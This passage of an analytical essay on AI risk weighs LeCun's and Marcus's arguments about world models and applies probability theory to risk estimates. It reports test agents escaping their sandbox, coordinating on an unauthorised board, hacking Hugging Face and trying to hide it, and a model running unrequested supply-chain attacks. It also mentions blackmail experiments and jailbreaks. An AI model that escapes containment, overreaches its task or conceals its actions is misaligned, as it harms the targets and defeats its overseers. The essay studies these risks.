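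On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, he released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and independent mathematicians ran several checkers on it. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the organisation behind Lean and the Mathlib Initiative as having "full confidence" in the proof, although people can hardly read it.

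Elon Musk took the proof to mean that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes LeCun's reply that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". He wrote that no car can yet drive itself anywhere in any conditions, though most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours. He added that no robot comes close to an eight-year-old. One commenter answered that the 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training, and another pointed out that driverless cars already carry customers.

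Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, also doubted that the achievement would carry over to other work. Alpöge guided Claude for months, and they relied on Lean and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over many years. Medicine and business have no comparable library. Marcus compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which was amazing but did not lead to much else.

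LeCun and Marcus have good answers to Musk. A proof checker can identify exactly where a system went wrong, but most human work offers no such feedback. GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest leading model as of early December, also seems uneven. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews new models, found that it had the intelligence but was a step back in many forms of usefulness (Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*). So these results don't show that language models have reached human level in every area.

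The findings also don't rule out reaching human-level AI with language models, and LeCun has not always ruled it out. In June, according to Observer, he conceded that building better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way". If that is right, missing world models would delay human-level AI but not prevent it.

The argument also depends on what "human-level" means. If it means matching people at everything, including driving and handling objects, then success in mathematics does little to refute LeCun's second premise. But the third premise, that only a human-level system could threaten humanity, is then hard to defend, because a system may not need to drive a car to do enormous damage. Carlsmith counts research, hacking, strategy and persuasion among the abilities that confer power, and a system could do much of this through a computer. If "human-level" means matching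 people at those tasks, the third premise is plausible, but ignorance of the physical world is no longer a good reason to think that language models will fall short.

### What a system needs in order to do harm

LeCun could reply that the physical world still matters, because computers need electricity and spare parts, and people run the power stations and make the chips. A system that killed everyone before robots could do this work would soon stop running. This is a good reason to doubt that a language model with long-term goals of its own would try to exterminate people in the next few years. It is a much weaker reason to doubt other disasters. A system could pay, deceive or threaten people into acting for it, and it could take control of a country while keeping alive the people it needed. It could also help a human attacker who doesn't care whether the power stations keep running.

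Skill at mathematics might also be more dangerous than it sounds, because encryption relies on some mathematical problems being hard. In early December, Mowshowitz noted joint statements on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, one from US security agencies and another from companies including Google and Microsoft. The government and the companies were urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz was waiting for the facts to become clearer, so it is too early to say how much AI contributed. But he warned against assuming that AI will be limited to some list of abilities.

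Tests of hacking give more direct evidence. In September the UK's AI Security Institute published results for an early version of Astra in simulated computer systems. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. Such an attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. Nobody had asked the model to do this, and the targets were outside the scope of the task. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3% of runs. The tests ran without OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks, so an ordinary user of Astra would probably see much lower rates.

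Even a low rate matters when a system runs many times. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one such attack in ten runs is 1 − 0.937¹⁰, or about 48%, for the older model and 1 − 0.708¹⁰, or about 97%, for Astra.

By then OpenAI's agents had already attacked a real company. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents taking a hacking test got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI described the attack in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated it independently. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.

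The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* adds that the agents used the boards to plan both the attack and their attempts to cover it up. The boards thus gave them a shared memory and a place to plan, both of which LeCun says language models lack. The article also says the agents were well coordinated and persistent but showed no superhuman intelligence.

These agents threatened one company, so the incident doesn't refute the claim that only a human-level system could threaten humanity. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers behind the independent report, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That is her judgement of how hard the remaining steps would be, which nobody has measured. In late October, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #192* that further hacks had not done major damage, but only because security testers and well-meaning hackers were behind most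 of the important ones.

The incident does count against the idea that a system below human level must be easy to contain. A company can run hundreds of copies of a model at once, and if the copies share what they find, they can be hard to contain even if none of them is brilliant.

### LeCun's answer about the sandboxes

LeCun answered in his October interview with Forlini that the agents had followed their instructions inside badly built "sandboxes", or test enclosures. He called such incidents "totally preventable" and said that many AI companies lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity.

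This answer is about instructions and engineering, and LeCun could give it even if every agent had a perfect model of the world. If anything, the agents' success in finding a way out is evidence against the premise that they can't plan.

The agents also probably didn't do exactly what people asked. OpenAI had asked them to take a hacking test, but nobody had asked them to set up a message board or attack Hugging Face. If they were still pursuing the assigned task by means OpenAI didn't intend, then "doing what they've been asked" includes the behaviour that Hinton fears, in which a system pursues its assigned goal and ignores everything else people want.

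LeCun is more convincing about the engineering. A better enclosure might well have stopped these agents, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also held OpenAI's management responsible. But preventable accidents can keep happening. According to The Nation, Anthropic's agents hacked four other companies and Meta's agents hacked one. OpenAI's agents also got into RubyGems, which supplies code to much of the software industry, though OpenAI called their actions there "benign". If AI companies understand security as poorly as LeCun thinks, we should expect more escapes as their agents improve.

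### Controlling the machines that AMI Labs wants to build

LeCun can't rely on missing world models to make AMI Labs' own systems safe, so everything depends on whether people could control them. His account of planning suggests one way. He told the audience at Brown that it "might be dangerous" for a system to act when it can't predict the consequences. A planner with a world model T could check the predicted result of each action before taking it. With U as the score from before, it would choose

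a* = argmaxₐ U(T(s, a)), subject to D(T(s, a)) ≤ d

where D measures the damage in the predicted state and d is the most that people will accept.

Suppose a controller can run a factory boiler at three settings, which produce 80, 100 and 120 units of steam at pressures of 6, 8 and 11 bar. If the pressure limit is 9 bar, the controller chooses the middle setting, no matter how highly it scores extra steam. Developers of a language model have no equally simple place to put such a limit, so they have to train the model to behave well or add filters around it.

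But the check depends on the accuracy of the prediction. If T wrongly predicts 8 bar for the highest setting, the controller will choose it and exceed the limit. Searching through more options makes this problem worse, as it does when the errors are in U. The limit also covers only the damage that D measures. A boiler can go wrong in a few well-known ways, but a human-level planner would need a D that covered nearly everything people care about, which is what the user of Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump failed to specify. LeCun may be right that a world model can make a machine easier to control, but it would also make the machine better at finding plans that cause harm the limit doesn't cover.

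An off switch helps only if someone knows when to use it. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face, that its own agents were probably responsible. The developer must also control the computers, but LeCun supports open models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) reports that he accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers so that governments will make such models illegal. Amodei denies calling for a ban, but he told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that once a developer has released a model openly, it is "entirely out of your hands". LeCun can consistently support open language models because he thinks they pose no threat to humanity. But if AMI Labs reached human-level intelligence and released its models openly, he could no longer rely on switching them off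 in a data centre.

People also sometimes build technology they think is unsafe. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Marcus finds it terrifying that people justify continuing to build a technology they consider dangerous.

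In Seoul, LeCun said that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than making jet aircraft. According to Alliancy, he wants governments to regulate uses of AI in areas such as health and transport, but not the technology itself. Aviation regulators, however, approve the design of an aircraft as well as supervising the airlines that fly it. LeCun also said that AI improves too gradually for an all-powerful system to appear suddenly. That may be true, but scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from about 0.5% to 62.7% within about six months, which leaves little time to write safety standards.

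### Marcus's opposite conclusion

Gary Marcus also thinks that language models lack proper world models, by which he means stable, up-to-date records of the things in some part of the world. He concludes that this makes them dangerous. For example, a rule against helping anyone make a biological weapon is useful only if the system can recognise which requests would help. Marcus thinks this requires connecting the words with a model of human biology and a model of the conversation. In his view, a language model has no reliable version of either, so it can't reliably enforce its own instructions. His evidence is that people have talked Claude out of following such a rule.

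He also describes an experiment in which Claude ran a small shop at Anthropic. An employee asked whether a staff discount made sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claude agreed that it didn't and announced that it would get rid of discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

The shop is a good example of unreliability, but the cause is less clear. A stable record would have helped if Claude lost track of its decision, but not if it remembered the decision and gave in when customers asked for a discount. The blackmail experiments suggest that a model can know a rule and still break it. An accurate world model may help a system apply a rule in unfamiliar cases, but the system also has to give the rule enough weight.

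LeCun disagrees with Marcus about how serious this problem is, and says in 박's report that developers can fine-tune a language model not to give dangerous answers. Fine-tuning can make such answers rare, but rare failures are enough for Marcus's argument. A model that breaks a rule once in 10,000 requests will break it about 1,000 times in 10 million. Whether anyone dies depends on what the rule was for and whether other safeguards catch the mistake.

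An unreliable system causes harm by failing at the work people have given it, while a takeover would require a system to succeed, over a long period, at something people were trying to prevent. Adding the kind of world model Marcus wants should make failures less common, but it could also make a system with bad goals harder to stop. The Hugging Face incident had features of both dangers, because the agents ignored the limits of their task and were skilled enough to do harm outside it.

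Marcus doesn't expect AI to wipe out humanity soon. In 2023 he worried that people might use AI to manipulate markets, that a government might blame the wrong country, and that the dispute might escalate to nuclear war. He said "I don't know" about extinction (Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*). He has since debated the subject on a podcast with Liron Shapira, who is much more worried. In *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*, Shapira says they disagree over whether the chance of doom is about 50% or less than 1%.

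In September 2026 Marcus wrote that nobody needs to worry about AI killing everyone by 2030. He doesn't believe machines are trying to take over the world or will be soon, though he presumes they will eventually be superintelligent. He also says that people who predict extinction have never convincingly explained how a superintelligent machine with a motive to kill everyone would do it. He thinks their warnings have mostly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, which he regards as a serious danger in itself.

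Marcus's complaint is a good one against confident predictions of extinction, since billions of people are spread over the whole planet and would fight back. It has less force against predictions of a permanent loss of human control, which could leave most people alive. It doesn't depend on missing world models, because he would ask the same question about a machine that understood the world better than any person.

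## How much a world-model finding should change an estimate of risk

Marcus could make that objection whatever researchers found inside a language model. But many other people cite such findings to explain how worried they are, and so make a claim about probability. Probability theory limits how far one finding should move an estimate of risk and rules out some combinations of views, though it can't establish how dangerous AI is.

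### The likelihood ratio

Let C be the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe by some date. Let W be the event that researchers look for a world model in a particular system and find one. W is evidence for C only if it is more likely when C is true than when C is false. The likelihood ratio measures the difference:

LR = P(W | C) / P(W | not C)

To update an estimate, we multiply the odds on C by this ratio. As an invented example, suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. She gives the search a 90% chance of succeeding if a catastrophe is coming and a 60% chance if it isn't. The ratio is 1.5, so a successful search raises the odds to 1.5 to 9, a probability of about 14%. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends this kind of updating for AI, starting from expert judgement and using model evaluation results as the new evidence.

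The bottom half of the ratio, the probability of the finding if no catastrophe is coming, is easy to overlook. An AI system capable of taking over would very probably have a world model, but plenty of harmless systems have one too, including Othello-GPT. If researchers were equally likely to find a world model whether or not a catastrophe was coming, the ratio would be 1 and the finding wouldn't be evidence either way.

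A result that everyone expected also changes the estimate little. If she had given the search a 99% chance of success if a catastrophe is coming and a 95% chance otherwise, a successful search would raise her estimate only from 10% to 10.4%. A failed search would be a surprise and would lower it to about 2%.

### Why both outcomes can't be bad news

The search either succeeds or it doesn't, so the probability of a catastrophe has two parts:

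P(C) = P(C | W) P(W) + P(C | not W) P(not W)

Today's estimate must therefore equal the average of what it would become after each outcome, weighted by each outcome's probability. In the first example, the overall probability of success is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 63%. Success would raise the estimate by about 4.3 percentage points, and failure would lower it by about 7.3. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise (0.63 × 4.3) and the fall (0.37 × 7.3) are both about 2.7 points, so they cancel out.

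Yudkowsky calls this rule *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. His example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard condemned witches' confessions and wrote about their trials in 1631. The court took a wicked life as proof that a woman was a witch, and a good life as proof too, because witches pretend to be virtuous. But if a good life is evidence of witchcraft, a wicked life has to be evidence against it. Likewise, if finding a world model raises someone's estimate of catastrophic risk, finding none must lower it.

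People can follow the rule and still expect to become more worried. In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith describes a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of leading to a waterfall. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of dying is 8%. A mile downstream, they will see a sign only if there is no waterfall. They will probably see no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%. They can't raise it to 10% now, because they have a 20% chance of seeing the sign, which would lower their estimate to zero.

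A risk estimate has at most a one in ten chance of ever growing tenfold, so someone who puts the risk at 1% should be at least 90% sure of never reaching 10%. Carlsmith found a related problem in his own estimates. He had put the chance of advanced, agentic AI arriving at 65% and originally put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, which implied a risk of only about 8% once such systems existed. On reflection, he expected to be much more worried than that when they arrived, so his 5% had been too low.

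A failed search also doesn't prove that a world model is absent. The first linear probes of Othello-GPT missed a representation of the board that was there. Suppose the search in the first example had missed half of the world models it would otherwise have found. A successful search would still raise the estimate to 14%, but a failed one would lower it only to 8% instead of 2.7%. People who cite a failed search as reassurance therefore need to know roughly how often such searches miss a world model that exists.

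### Inconsistency and disagreement

The averaging rule applies to one person's estimates of one risk, so two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same finding without either breaking it.

Hinton and Ng both think that language models understand the world, so their estimates of risk already reflect that. They disagree about P(C | W), the risk given that a world model exists. More findings like Othello-GPT would not bring their estimates closer, because both would expect such findings. Ng may think that P(C | W) and P(C | not W) are equal, which would make world models irrelevant to the risk of a takeover. Hinton regards the stochastic-parrot view as false comfort, which suggests that he would worry less if it were true. To be consistent, anyone who cites understanding as a reason for alarm must also worry less if models lack it.

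LeCun cites language models' lack of world models as a reason not to worry about them. If someone finds that a language model does have a world model in his sense, he should become somewhat more worried. Under the rule, his level of worry could stay the same only if P(C | W) equaled P(C | not W), and then the lack of a world model would be no reason for calm.

By the same rule, Marcus should worry less about a system found to have a stable world model. He and LeCun have different harms in mind, and one person can hold both views. Suppose, using invented numbers, that having a world model raises the chance of a takeover from 0.5% to 2% and lowers the chance of a deadly accident from 6% to 3%. If the two disasters never happen together, the total risk is 6.5% without a world model and 5% with one, so finding one should lower the estimate of total risk.

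A person who takes both Hinton's and Marcus's warnings seriously can therefore be consistent if she estimates the risk of each harm separately. If she treats both harms as a single "AI risk" and says it goes up whatever researchers find, she makes the same mistake as the witch-hunters.

If a disturbing result from an experiment would raise someone's estimate of risk, a reassuring result from the same experiment has to lower it. In 2018, Carlsmith overheard a person worried about AI come close to rejecting this principle by saying, "I will accept empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort."

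A more careful worrier might say that nothing we can observe now will distinguish a safe future from a disastrous one. That view is consistent, but it makes every likelihood ratio 1, so someone who holds it can't count today's experiments as support. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding a lack of evidence behind untestable theories. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* makes a related complaint about an old scenario in which an AI improves itself enormously within days or months. People who took the scenario seriously now say their model allowed for it but didn't predict it. Nobody can work out a likelihood ratio for such a view unless its supporters say beforehand how likely they think each result is.

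### An example in which the sign changes

A world model can affect several parts of an argument at once. Let D be the chance that a system becomes dangerously capable, M the chance that it is misaligned if it does, and F the chance that safeguards then fail. The risk is their product:

R = D × M × F

Suppose finding a world model raises D, because the system is more likely to cope with new situations. Suppose it also lowers M, because a system that already represents what people want may be easier to train to act on it. The numbers in the table are invented.

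| | No world model found | Found, M falls a little | Found, break-even | Found, M falls more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, dangerous capability | 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| M, misalignment given capability | 30% | 27% | 24% | 21% |
| F, failure of safeguards | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| R, risk | 2.4% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 2.1% |

The finding multiplies D by 1.25, so the risk stays the same if the finding also multiplies M by 1/1.25, or 0.8, which lowers M to 24%. The finding raises the risk if M falls only to 27%, and lowers it if M falls to 21%. Nobody can estimate the chance of misalignment to within three percentage points, so two sensible people could easily disagree about whether the finding raises or lowers the risk.

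F cancels out of the comparison only if the finding doesn't affect it. A system with a better model of its surroundings might be better at getting past safeguards. If F rose from 20% to 23% in the last column, the risk would be slightly over 2.4% and the reduction in risk would disappear. But researchers who can read a system's world model might be able to build better safeguards.

Even in the second column, where success is bad news, it raises the risk only slightly. If the search was equally likely to succeed or fail, the risk was 2.55% beforehand and rises to 2.7% after a success, a likelihood ratio of about 1.06.

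D also can't go above 100%. Someone who already puts it at 90% can raise it by a factor of at most 1.11, and a fall in M from 30% to 27% would cancel that. Many people may be in this position. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of prediction. According to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Yet the sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe by then at 0.12%, while the concerned group put it at 20%. Evidence that AI will become very capable could do little to close that gap, because both groups already expected it.

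*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects that such estimates present speculation as measurement. This is a good reason not to base a law on the 2.7% in the table. But the averaging rule still applies, because even someone who refuses to give a number can notice that she treats both outcomes as bad news.

A single probability also doesn't show how much of it is ignorance. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines a die of which we have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. He calls the share of sides that we know have a star (one in six) our belief, and the share that could have one (four in six) the plausibility. Going by the three sides we have seen, we might put the probability of a star at one in three. If the other three sides also turn out to have one star and two blanks, the probability is still one in three, but belief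 has risen to that figure and plausibility has fallen to it, so we are no longer guessing. A world-model finding at the break-even point would leave the risk at 2.4%, but it could be useful in the same way, because we would know more about where the risk came from.

### Direct tests of capability

A barometer is good evidence about whether it is raining until someone looks out of the window. After that it adds almost nothing about whether it is raining now, though it may still help to predict whether the rain will last. Statisticians say that the view from the window screens off the barometer. In symbols, let A be the claim that a system has some ability and K the result of testing it directly. The test screens off the internal evidence W if

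P(A | K, W) = P(A | K)

Suppose evaluators have watched a model break into 80 of 100 test networks. If they then found that it keeps an internal map of each network, their estimate of how often it can break into similar networks would barely change, because they have already measured that directly.

The map matters if they want to know how the model would do against a network with a different design. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that they think the model is equally likely to use a map or to rely on a stock of tricks for common layouts. They give it a 70% chance of succeeding against the new design if it uses a map and 20% if it relies on tricks, so their overall estimate is 45%. If they then find the map and confirm by editing it that the model uses it, their estimate rises to 70%. Finding a map by probing alone would justify a smaller rise.

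Suppose the hacking test has a likelihood ratio of 3 for catastrophe, which raises an estimate of 10% to 25%, and the internal map has a ratio of 1.5 when nothing else is known. If the map is relevant only because it makes the model good at breaking into networks like those in the test, the estimate should stay close to 25%. Multiplying by 1.5 as well would ignore screening off and count the same evidence twice, giving 33%.

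Evidence from inside a model is much more informative about an ability when the model has failed a test of that ability than when it has passed. The evaluators may have given the model poor instructions, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. In either case, the internal evidence could reveal an ability that the test missed.

The hacking test also doesn't measure what *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls a system's propensity to use a dangerous capability harmfully, so evidence about that propensity can still change the estimate of risk even when the test result is known.

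By late 2026, evaluators had measured many abilities of large language models directly. A new world-model finding is therefore less informative about what current systems can do than the Othello-GPT result was in 2022 about what language models might come to do. It still helps in judging how these systems will cope in situations that nobody has tested, or can safely test.

### From a small network to a particular large model

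Othello-GPT refutes the claim that a network trained only to predict sequences can never form a world model, since the result would have been impossible if the claim were true. The same result is weak evidence about whether a particular large model represents something specific, such as the layout of a company's computers.

The Othello result is weak evidence that a large language model represents computer networks, because a small network might well learn a simple board whether or not the large model has such a representation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the result had a probability of 80% if the large model has the representation and 60% if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.33, which raises an estimate of 50% to 57%. A successful edit inside the large model itself might have a probability of 80% if the representation exists and 10% if it doesn't. That ratio is 8, which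 would raise the estimate from 50% to 89%.

The effect on the estimated risk of catastrophe is smaller still. Suppose the risk is 12% if the large model has the representation and 8% if it doesn't. If the two cases start out equally likely, the initial estimate is 10%. The Othello result raises it to 10.3%, and the direct experiment raises it to 11.6%.

Repeating the Othello experiment adds limited evidence. Yuan and Søgaard's seven models make it much less likely that the original result was a fluke of one network, but all seven learned the same game, so the differences between Othello and ordinary text apply to all of them. Published results from small networks may also be a biased sample, because researchers choose domains with a clear state to look for, and successful searches are easier to publish.

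There is still a good case for studying small networks. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that even indirect experiments on the risk usually require building powerful AI, which would add to the risk if it is real. It proposes looking for theoretical models instead, and considers which of them would be informative enough to test the arguments. Othello-GPT can be judged by the same standard. It is a useful test of claims about internal representation because it has a board, but it can't test claims about goals, opponents or safeguards because it has none of these.

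### What would change forecasters' minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure how much observations would change people's estimates of risk. Two groups, one concerned about AI risk and one sceptical, spent eight weeks looking for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them. That figure is an average over both possible answers, so a clear result might close more. But if learning about dangerous abilities in real systems would close so little of the gap, learning that a small network represents a game board internally should close much less.

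The sceptics generally weren't persuaded by theoretical arguments, but said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The concerned group cared more about progress on alignment. So the same observation could matter a lot to one group and very little to the other.

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people and turned their answers into 75 questions about the future of AI. Eight highly skilled forecasters then estimated how the answer to each question would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The most informative question in the main comparison was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. On average, the answer would settle about 6.3% of a forecaster's uncertainty. A question about power-seeking by AI scored 1.6%, and one about machines matching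 human intelligence scored 0.14%. A question scores low if the forecaster is already nearly sure of the answer, or if the answer would make little difference to their estimate.

The sample was small and many of the forecasts were quick guesses, so the exact scores mean little. The forecasters were also predicting how they would react, and nobody has yet checked whether they react that way. Still, questions about what AI does tended to score better than popular questions about how advanced it becomes.

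It can be hard to tell whether an observation should raise or lower an estimate of risk. Will Aldred, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* announcement, was surprised that experts considered extinction more than twice as likely after a "warning shot" as without one. A warning shot is evidence that AI is dangerous, which raises M in the notation of the worked example, but it might also frighten governments and companies into acting, which would lower F.

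McCaslin and colleagues also had to make their questions precise. They give "major progress in interpretability by 2030" as an example of a prompt that nobody could score until someone defined "major". "Researchers find a world model in a language model" has the same problem, because the answer could depend on which definition of "world model" is used.

Looking for evidence about the doubtful link itself is usually better. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, considers the evidence for misalignment and power-seeking separately. The table does the same for each link between a world model and a disaster. Because of the averaging rule, each link needs both a result that would lower the estimate and one that would raise it.

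| Link in the argument | Observation that should raise the estimate | Observation that should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| A particular large model has a connected world model. | Editing one fact inside it changes its answers to many related questions in the right way. | Careful edits change one answer and leave related answers as they were. |
| The world model helps it in unfamiliar situations. | It predicts the results of its actions in a redesigned environment and succeeds there. | Its performance collapses after small changes to a familiar environment. |
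| The system is capable of something dangerous. | It copies itself, avoids shutdown or breaks into well-defended computers in a realistic test. | Several generations of stronger models fail such tests despite serious efforts to get the best out of them. |
| It has lasting goals that nobody intended. | It pursues the same unrequested outcome under many unrelated instructions. | The unwanted behaviour disappears when the instructions change. |
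| It knows what people want but won't act on it. | It explains why an action is wrong, then takes it when another goal competes and it seems unaware of a test. | It gives up the competing goal in the same conditions, without help from outside filters. |
| Safeguards fail. | Agents escape from a well-built enclosure, and the developer takes days to notice. | Independent attackers can't get agents out, or the developer detects and stops every escape quickly. |
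| People lose control permanently. | AI systems keep many people in a country from voting or using their money, and the authorities can't reverse it. | After a serious incident, governments and companies shut down the systems responsible and prevent a repeat. |
| People die because they relied on an unreliable system. | Fatal errors increase as hospitals, armies or utilities give AI more work. | Fatal errors stay below the human rate in the same work, including in unusual cases. |
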